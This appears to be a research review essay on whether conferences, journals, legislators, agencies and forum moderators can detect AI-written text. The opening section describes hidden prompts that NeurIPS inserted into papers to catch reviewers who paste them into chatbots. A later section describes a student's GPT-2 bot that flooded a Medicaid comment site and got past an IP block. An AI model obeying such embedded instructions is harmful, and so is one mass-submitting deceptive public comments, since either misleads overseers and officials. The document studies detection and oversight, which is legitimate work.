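In 2026, NeurIPS also put hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. The conference bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, because the papers are confidential, but lets them use chatbots for background research. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes the reaction.

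Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover with eight papers to review, objected that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. He had found the instructions by accident when converting a PDF to a Word file made some of them visible. Authors have sometimes hidden instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from chatbots, so Auer assumed that had happened here and marked the paper for rejection. He changed his mind after finding instructions in a second paper and reading about them on Reddit. He pointed out that other reviewers might be rejecting papers for the same reason without ever learning that the authors hadn't added the instructions.

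Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own paper. She called the prompts a "poor mechanism" that might filter out some problems but wouldn't fix peer review. She thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the most visible part of peer review.

Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, replied that hidden prompts were feasible and had caught hundreds of reviewers breaking the rules. He also reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated text.

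Shah's reply shows that the method works and that many people like it, but doesn't address the harm to authors. NeurIPS tells reviewers who ask about the prompts not to penalise the paper. This doesn't help when a reviewer is sure that the author is guilty and never asks. The conference could have warned every reviewer that it had inserted instructions, without revealing the phrases. NeurIPS told The Transmitter that discussing the details would make the prompts less effective, but ICML caught 506 people with a method that was already public.

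Atito's observation also raises a concern about false flags. The Transmitter gives "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper" as examples of the phrases, and a person could easily write either. ICML guarded against false flags by drawing phrases at random for each paper. If NeurIPS used the same few stock phrases throughout, an honest reviewer would be much more likely to be falsely flagged. NeurIPS may have had other safeguards that it didn't disclose.

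### Screening position papers

Organisers also screen papers before review. NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. In 2026 it required authors to write these papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The track's chairs used the detector Pangram to enforce the rule (NeurIPS, 2026).

Pangram divides a paper into passages and classifies each one. A paper's score is the percentage of passages that Pangram classes as AI-generated. The chairs were surprised by how many papers scored 100%, and worried that a long passage might be flagged because of a few AI sentences. They therefore ran the test again with shorter passages, which gave these results for the 2026 submissions:

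| Length of passage | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

The chairs based their decisions on the shorter passages. They rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without a normal right of appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with other suspicious submissions. The other 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or not declared it. For 123 more papers, with scores between 80% and 90%, the chairs asked the authors to prove that they had followed the rule.

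These thresholds were lenient. When the chairs tested ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, only seven scored 90% or more with the shorter passages. None of the 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, reached 50% with the longer passages.

#### Whether polished text looks AI-written

The chairs also tested whether Pangram flags authors who only used AI to polish their own prose. They had GPT-5.5 edit short extracts from ten of the 2022 papers in six permitted or borderline ways, from proofreading to translation. Pangram classed none of the 60 results as AI-generated. But 60 is a small sample, and a detector that wrongly flagged 3% of edited passages would still make no errors in 60 tests about one time in six.

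Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found a similar error rate in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They had AI models polish thousands of peer reviews from 2017 or earlier without changing their content. Pangram classed none of the original reviews as AI but 3.1% of the polished ones. The team, which includes Shah, concludes that conferences can't enforce a rule that allows only polishing. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, so if all the reviewers had polished their work this way, a 3% error rate would have produced more than 2,250 false accusations.

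Saha and colleagues think their result need not contradict the rejections of position papers. Each review was about as long as one of Pangram's passages, while a paper contains many. If errors in different passages were independent, a polished paper would almost never have half of its passages flagged. But the errors may not be independent, because if Pangram misclassifies an author's style in one passage, it may do so throughout the paper.

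They also question Pangram's widely reported claim that AI generated 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026. AI polishing can't explain much of that figure. Even if all the remaining reviewers had polished their reviews with AI, a 3.1% error rate would lower the estimate only to about 19%. Reviews in which AI expanded a person's notes are a bigger uncertainty, because it isn't obvious whether they should count as AI-generated.

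#### The human part of the screening

The NeurIPS chairs describe human review at the appeal stage, when the 123 papers' authors had to supply a version history showing the text before and after AI edits. The chairs' team would then check that the AI had added no new substance and that the authors had verified the result. The chairs don't describe anyone reading the flagged papers to judge whether AI had written them. A version history is probably better evidence than anyone's impression of the prose, but checking it tests the authors' records, not the overseers' ability to recognise AI writing.

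The screening also removed the papers that would have been most useful for testing reviewers. A conference could test them by keeping the detector's scores secret until the reviews were in, then comparing the scores with the reviewers' comments and ratings. Reviewers would then spend hours on papers that the conference meant to reject, which is the burden the NeurIPS rule was supposed to spare them. Sending them only a small random sample of the flagged papers would reduce that burden.

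### When editors judge AI reviews blind

Area chairs can detect AI reviews by looking for bad ones only if AI reviews are worse than human ones, and two studies from 2026 suggest that they can be better.

Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, collected the 77 original human reviews of 40 papers submitted to a cardiology journal, 20 accepted and 20 rejected. They had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini write 41 more. Two investigators rewrote all 118 reviews in one format and removed features typical of AI, such as numbered lists and formulaic openings. Two editors who didn't know the reviews' origins then scored each one from 0 to 2 on seven qualities, including balance and precision.

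The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues report that the AI reviews were significantly better on five of the seven qualities, but by their own figures it was six, all except politeness.

The AI reviews matched the journal's final decision on 67.5% of papers, and the human reviewers' majority view matched it on 71.9%. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison also favours the human reviewers, because the journal's editors presumably had their reviews when making the decision.

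In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, the Harvard researchers King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with 134 reviews by unusually good human reviewers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 papers, and GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews in pairs. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it whichever one came first (Dolan 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). AI won 132 of the 134 comparisons and the human reviewers won none.

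Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs of reviews each without knowing which review was which. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). If the judgments were independent, the true preference rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 96%, but the real uncertainty is larger because only three people made the judgments.

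The editors hadn't read the papers, so they couldn't easily tell a sharp criticism from a confidently stated mistake. A separate check of the reviews' claims suggests that this didn't give the AI reviews an unfair advantage. The paper under review contradicted 5.5% of the claims checked in the AI reviews and 15.9% of those checked in the human reviews.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several criticisms of the study. Almost all the papers were quantitative, an AI model devised the criteria for comparing reviews, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. Erz still believes AI is excellent at reviewing, and uses it on his own drafts. The point about expertise matters most for an audit, because an area chair usually knows the field and can look at the paper.

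#### What the editors weren't asked

These studies compare quality under blind conditions. The cardiology editors scored the reviews without guessing their origin, and the Harvard editors were asked to choose the better review. An editor could have recognised every AI review and preferred it anyway. Zancanaro and colleagues admit that some clues may have survived the rewriting, and expect that any resulting bias would favour AI because it is new. The bias could equally favour human reviews, since people usually give lower ratings to work labelled as AI. The recommendations were another clue, because every AI review called for major revision or rejection, while some human reviewers recommended minor changes or acceptance.

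AI reviews aren't always better than human ones. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the studies where AI reviews did better, the cardiology team used the models' deep research modes, and the Harvard team ran Claude at its highest reasoning setting. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot at the last minute may get a much worse review. Area chairs who look for poor quality might therefore catch the most careless AI reviews but miss the careful ones, and they might also flag some bad human reviews.

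### Asking authors about their own papers

Shah tried a more direct approach at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), where he is one of the chief editors, by questioning authors instead of examining their text. He published the results on TMLR's blog on 16 September 2026 as *Asking Authors About Their Own Papers*. The details here come from a Chinese report on his post, 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026).

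Submissions to TMLR had tripled in a year, and single-author submissions had risen thirteenfold. The journal was rejecting about 53% of papers without review, up from 6% in 2023. During a two-week shift in August, Shah informally picked ten papers that were due to be rejected this way and invited their authors to a conversation first.

One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy to talk and one didn't turn up. Shah discussed the other seven papers with their authors, asking about the basic problem, the notation and the claimed results, then about technical details. One author answered everything. For three papers, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with the details. The last three papers each had a single author, and none of the three could answer even the basic questions. Two seemed to have almost no understanding of their own papers, and the third couldn't find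 where the paper supported key results in its abstract.

After the meetings, two authors who had failed the basic questions emailed Shah written answers. Pangram classed both emails as entirely AI-generated. TMLR rejected all ten papers, but it invited the author who had answered every question to resubmit, because that paper's only problem was a serious error, which the author acknowledged.

The interviews test whether authors understand their work, not whether they wrote it. An author could let AI write every sentence, study the result and pass, while someone who wrote the paper unaided could fail through nerves or poor spoken English, though they could probably still say what the problem was. Shah wanted to know whether authors could take responsibility for what they had signed. He doesn't object to AI as such, and used it himself to help read the papers.

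The trial also can't show how well TMLR's editors pick out such papers. Shah interviewed only authors whose papers were already heading for rejection, and he knew this when he questioned them. Some authors whose papers the editors sent out for review might have done just as badly. To find out, the journal could draw papers at random from both groups and have an interviewer question their authors without knowing which group each paper came from.

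## Legislators, regulators and forum moderators

Shah could invite ten authors to talk about their papers, but a legislator's office can't talk to everyone who emails it, and public agencies and forum moderators often don't know who is writing to them. All three have to use the text and a few details about the sender to decide what to answer, consider or remove.

### Letters to state legislators

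The clearest correspondence test of AI text so far is *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University. In 2020 they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators, an average of four or five each, and compared how often the legislators answered the human-written and AI-generated ones.

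Students from a Cornell political club wrote letters arguing the right-wing and left-wing sides of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that the researchers trained GPT-3 on twelve letters, one for each side of each issue, then had it write 100 new letters for each of the twelve positions, or 1,200 in all.

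Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) describes how Kreps and Kriner prepared their test letters. They phoned about 30 offices in seven states to ask how many emails they received each week, so that the letters wouldn't look like spam, and decided to send one every other day. They made up the senders' names by combining common first names from the Social Security Administration with common surnames from the Census Bureau.

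The legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the AI letters. Assuming the emails are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.9-point gap is 1.1 to 2.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap is small compared with the 83% of human letters that went unanswered, but it means the AI letters received 11% fewer replies, or about 300 fewer, than they would have at the human rate.

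The gap also varied by issue. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner report that AI letters had reply rates about four percentage points lower than human letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. If human letters on those issues got replies at the average rate, AI letters got nearly a quarter fewer. On gun control and health the rates were nearly identical, and on education the AI letters got slightly more replies, though chance could explain that. With roughly 2,700 letters of each kind per issue, each gap is uncertain by about two points either way.

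Kreps and Kriner suggest that GPT-3's letters on the second group of issues were almost indistinguishable from human ones. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that GPT-3 did not reliably produce consistent right-wing letters on gun control. The inconsistencies don't seem to have reduced the number of replies by much.

The choice of texts might explain the pattern instead. If the human emails all used the same twelve letters that GPT-3 learned from, each issue had only two human texts, and one unusually good letter about policing could have caused much of the gap on that issue. Each student letter would also have gone out about 1,350 times under different names, compared with 13 or 14 times for each AI letter. Staff who compared the emails they received might then have taken the student letters for an organised campaign, which would have hidden part of any penalty for AI.

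### Whether the legislators could tell

The experiment directly shows only that AI-written letters to legislators got about nine-tenths as many replies as student-written ones, with both kinds sent in the names of fictitious people. Gothamist goes further, reporting that the legislators couldn't tell the letters apart. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) similarly cites the experiment as showing that legislators largely can't distinguish machine-written messages from human ones.

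Kreps and Kriner treated replies as a measure of credibility because they assumed a busy legislator wouldn't answer a clearly robotic letter. But in one of their own examples, a legislator replied despite noticing that something was wrong. The AI letter, about gun rights, came from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. The legislator asked whether Rebecca was really the sender's name, but also agreed with the letter and requested a meeting. The experiment counted this as a reply like any other. GPT-3 may not have caused the mismatch, since the researchers had drawn the senders' names from separate lists.

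The legislator doesn't seem to have suspected a machine, and mentioned knowing people whose names could be male or female. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, staff who found a letter odd were more likely to suspect a form letter or an out-of-state campaign than AI.

The reply rates are compatible with very different amounts of recognition. Suppose the AI letters were otherwise as good as the students', and staff never mistook a student's letter for a machine's. The 11% shortfall then implies the following:

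| What staff did after recognising an AI letter | Share of AI letters they recognised |
|---|---|
| Never answered it | 11% |
| Answered half as often as usual | 22% |
| Answered three-quarters as often as usual | 44% |
| Answered as often as usual | Any share, because something else caused the gap |

If GPT-3's letters were duller than the human-written ones, or spam filters stopped more of them, staff may have recognised none. The figures also cover only letters that an office would otherwise have answered, so staff could have recognised every AI letter among those they would have ignored anyway without changing the reply rate.

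#### Signs of a false constituent

After the experiment, Kreps and Kriner told the legislators about it, and several wrote back to explain what had made them suspicious. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that some had ignored emails with no sign of a local connection, and others knew their districts so well that an unfamiliar name made them suspicious. One legislator from a less affluent district said constituents there "write like they talk", and had dismissed the more formal letters as spam or as coming from somewhere else.

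Kreps found these answers heartening, but the same signs would have counted against the students' letters. Their senders didn't live in the district either, and Cornell undergraduates probably don't write like that legislator's constituents. The legislators correctly noticed that the letters weren't local, but this doesn't show that they could tell a machine wrote them. They also gave their reasons only after learning about the experiment.

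Offices that ignored both kinds of letter made the gap in response rates look smaller. If a third of offices answered no test letters, the others would have answered about 26% of the human letters and 23% of the AI ones, a gap of nearly three percentage points instead of two. The relative gap would still be 11%, so it is the better figure to compare with other audits.

Sending several letters to each office may also have raised suspicion. Five letters, sent one every other day, would arrive within about nine days, much closer together than the weekly enquiries that seem to have made mortgage lenders suspicious in Balfe and colleagues' study. But legislators' offices get so much political mail that five letters on different issues might not stand out. Counting only the first letter to each office would avoid the problem but leave about 3,600 letters of each kind, too few to reliably detect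 a gap this small.

One article about the experiment seems to have mixed up the letters. The New Republic and Brookings both print the same two openings from letters against gun control, one hoping that the letter finds the legislator well and the other complaining about a television interview. Brookings attributes the first to GPT-3 and the second to a student, and The New Republic does the reverse. Kreps and Kriner wrote the Brookings article, so its version is more likely to be right. The reversal may only be an editing slip, but it suggests that the prose didn't make the mistake obvious.

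### Comments to a Medicaid consultation

American federal agencies ask the public to comment on many proposed rules and must consider the relevant comments. Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, had seen how much advocacy groups valued these consultations. The Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020) reports that he realised how easily someone could use bots to flood them.

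Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes a test he ran in October 2019 with AI-generated comments on a consultation about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Idaho had asked the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) for permission to change its programme. Weiss collected 18,896 comments on similar proposals in 17 other states, changed the place names to Idaho ones, and used the comments to train the smallest version of GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. The trained model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant, so he tested GPT-2's better work.

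A program on an old laptop submitted the comments over four days, pausing for random intervals. After 897 comments, the website stopped loading on Weiss's computer. He couldn't tell whether the agency or a company that delivered its web pages had blocked him, but the likely trigger was the number of submissions from one IP address. He sent the other 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt without difficulty. His comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 in the consultation.

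Weiss had ended each comment with one of ten three-character tags. On the first working day after the consultation closed, he gave CMS the tags and a full list of his comments and withdrew them all. The agency agreed to disregard them.

#### The recognition test

Weiss then tested whether online workers, instead of officials, could recognise the bot's comments. To qualify, a worker had to classify at least five of six easy examples correctly, and 108 of 198 did. Each of the 108 then judged 20 comments drawn from a pool of 50 by the bot and 50 by people, and could earn a bonus for doing well.

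The workers classified comments correctly 49.6% of the time. They identified 31% of the bot's comments and wrongly attributed 33% of the human ones to a bot (d′ ≈ −0.06), so they could not tell the two apart and tended to answer "human" for both. No worker who saw the bot's comment from an invented "physician and health educator" identified it as a bot's. The human comments that workers most often mistook for a bot's had typing errors, capital letters, or a leftover "[Insert Comment Here]", probably from a campaign group's template.

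The title of Weiss's paper claims more than this test can support. The workers saw only 20 comments, all under 500 characters, and spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each. An official who read the whole file might have noticed that arguments were repeated, or that more than half of the comments ended in one of ten odd tags. The study doesn't show whether officials would have noticed, because Weiss withdrew the comments so promptly that they may never have read them closely.

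He also submitted no human-written comments for comparison, so this was closer to a security test than to an audit. It showed that the website would accept AI text in bulk, and that the usual way of finding fake comments, which is to look for the same phrases in different combinations, wouldn't work on GPT-2's comments because they weren't built from a template. Analysts had used that method to expose most of the fakes among the about 22 million comments that the Federal Communications Commission received on its internet rules in 2017.

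An audit of officials would also need to establish what they are supposed to do with a comment they suspect came from a bot. Agencies can disregard comments under obviously false names, such as the ten 2017 comments from "Elvis Presley", but they may have to answer a relevant argument whoever wrote it. An official who recognised a bot's comment might therefore treat it like a person's. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, recommends changing the rules so that agencies may disregard submissions shown to come fraudulently from bots. That would give officials a clearer reason to report their suspicions.

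### Bots on eight platforms

Forum moderators often have rules against AI text or automated accounts. In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues tested whether eight platforms enforced such rules. The team, based mainly at the University of Notre Dame, opened accounts by hand on X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn. They then used a program to log in and post material from OpenAI's models, and checked until the end of July 2024 whether anyone had removed it.

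The researchers conclude that every platform failed to detect and stop their bots. That is a little unfair to Meta, which suspended their first three accounts on Facebook and their first three on Instagram before the fourth attempt succeeded on each. They suspect Meta caught the earlier accounts because they logged in too often and had no profile pictures. The other platforms took no action against the accounts, though TikTok made them pass repeated tests designed to block bots.

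For ethical reasons, almost all the posts consisted of the single word "test". A person could have typed the same word, so no moderator could have recognised it as AI-generated. The team acknowledges this but still presents the lack of action on Mastodon as a sign that moderators find it hard to spot bots. On Reddit, the team posted in its own private forum, where the post broke no rule and no other moderator would see it.

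The test therefore measured how platforms respond to automated behaviour. But it had no control group, and a new human user with a false name, no photograph and repeated logins might also have lost three Facebook accounts.

### What Reddit moderators look for

In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023), 15 volunteer Reddit moderators describe how they try to recognise AI text. The researchers interviewed them in the summer of 2023, having deliberately chosen people from forums that restricted AI. Together, the moderators looked after more than 100 forums.

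Twelve of the 15 moderators looked for patterns in the text, such as certain phrases or repetitive arguments. Six checked the sender's account, including its age and whether the style suddenly changed between posts. Four relied on knowing how people normally write in their forum, and four on knowing the subject. A moderator of r/museum, for example, would be suspicious of a sixteenth-century French painter nobody had heard of. Lloyd and colleagues left out the more specific signs to avoid helping people escape detection.

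Six moderators also pasted suspicious posts into detection software, but they didn't fully trust it. One had tried a tool on r/WritingPrompts, a fiction forum, and found that "every poem got flagged as AI". Because a false accusation can drive a member away, some moderators watched an account for a while or talked to its owner before acting. These checks take far longer than generating a post.

Most of the moderators were confident that their methods worked, but moderators seldom learn for certain whether AI wrote a post they removed, and they never hear about the AI posts they missed. Nine of the 15 thought AI posts were below their forum's standard, perhaps partly because the bad ones are the ones they recognise. Seven believed that AI posts had become rarer since their forums banned them, but members may instead have become better at hiding their use of AI. A moderator of r/news was more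 doubtful. He thought his team caught the obvious cases but said "there has to be a lot that we're missing".

Some of these signs would fail against a careful opponent. A sudden change of style can expose a member who starts using a chatbot, but not an account that has used one from the beginning. Knowing the facts helps more on a history forum than on one where people argue about opinions. Two of the moderators worked on r/changemyview, and neither was very worried about AI. The Zurich researchers later ran their AI accounts there and reported that no user had raised a suspicion of AI.

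The interviews suggest that an audit of moderators would need to match the accounts as well as the texts. Comparing AI posts from week-old accounts with human posts from established ones would mostly test whether moderators distrust newcomers. The interviews also suggest that the AI posts must break the forum's rules, because leaving up a permitted post is not a mistake. A moderator of r/AskHistorians would accept an answer that an expert wrote in German and had ChatGPT translate, while r/WritingPrompts bans any use of AI.

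### Field tests with current models

No published field test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how often moderators remove AI-generated and human-written posts. One of the closest studies, *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), instead measures how common machine-written text is on Reddit and how users engage with it. It cites an earlier estimate that AI generated about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024.

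A researcher could extend this approach to removals without planting any posts. She would save posts as soon as they appeared, because software may remove some within seconds. She would then classify them with a detector and check a week later which ones the moderators had taken down. As with Isley and colleagues' admissions essays, a higher removal rate for AI posts wouldn't prove that moderators had recognised them as AI-generated.

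*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI system that wrote "Community Notes" alongside human writers for three months on X, where users write and rate these short corrections to misleading posts. The AI and the human writers chose different posts. Video appeared in 49% of the posts with only an AI note, compared with 26% of those with only human notes. Simply comparing their ratings would therefore mix the effect of the writer with the effect of the topic. The 814 posts that received both kinds of note allow a fairer comparison, but it would show which notes the raters preferred, not whether they recognised AI writing.

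Users of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI judge together whether images, videos and recordings are real. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) analyses 7,945 of the forum's posts. This is blind judging in public, since the members know they are looking for AI-generated media, and the material isn't text. Still, a team of moderators might do better by pooling their reasons than any of them would alone.

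Nobody appears to have repeated Kreps and Kriner's experiment with a current model either. A repeat would differ from the original in at least two ways. The AI letters would be better, and the staff reading them would know that chatbots can write letters. Schiff and colleagues are studying how such awareness affects political communication. If the gap in replies between AI and human letters changed, a researcher who used only new letters couldn't tell which difference had caused it. To find out, she could also resend some of the 2020 letters, both GPT-3's and the students'. A change in the gap between those old letters would suggest that the staff now read letters differently, while a difference in replies between the old and new AI letters would suggest an effect of the newer model.
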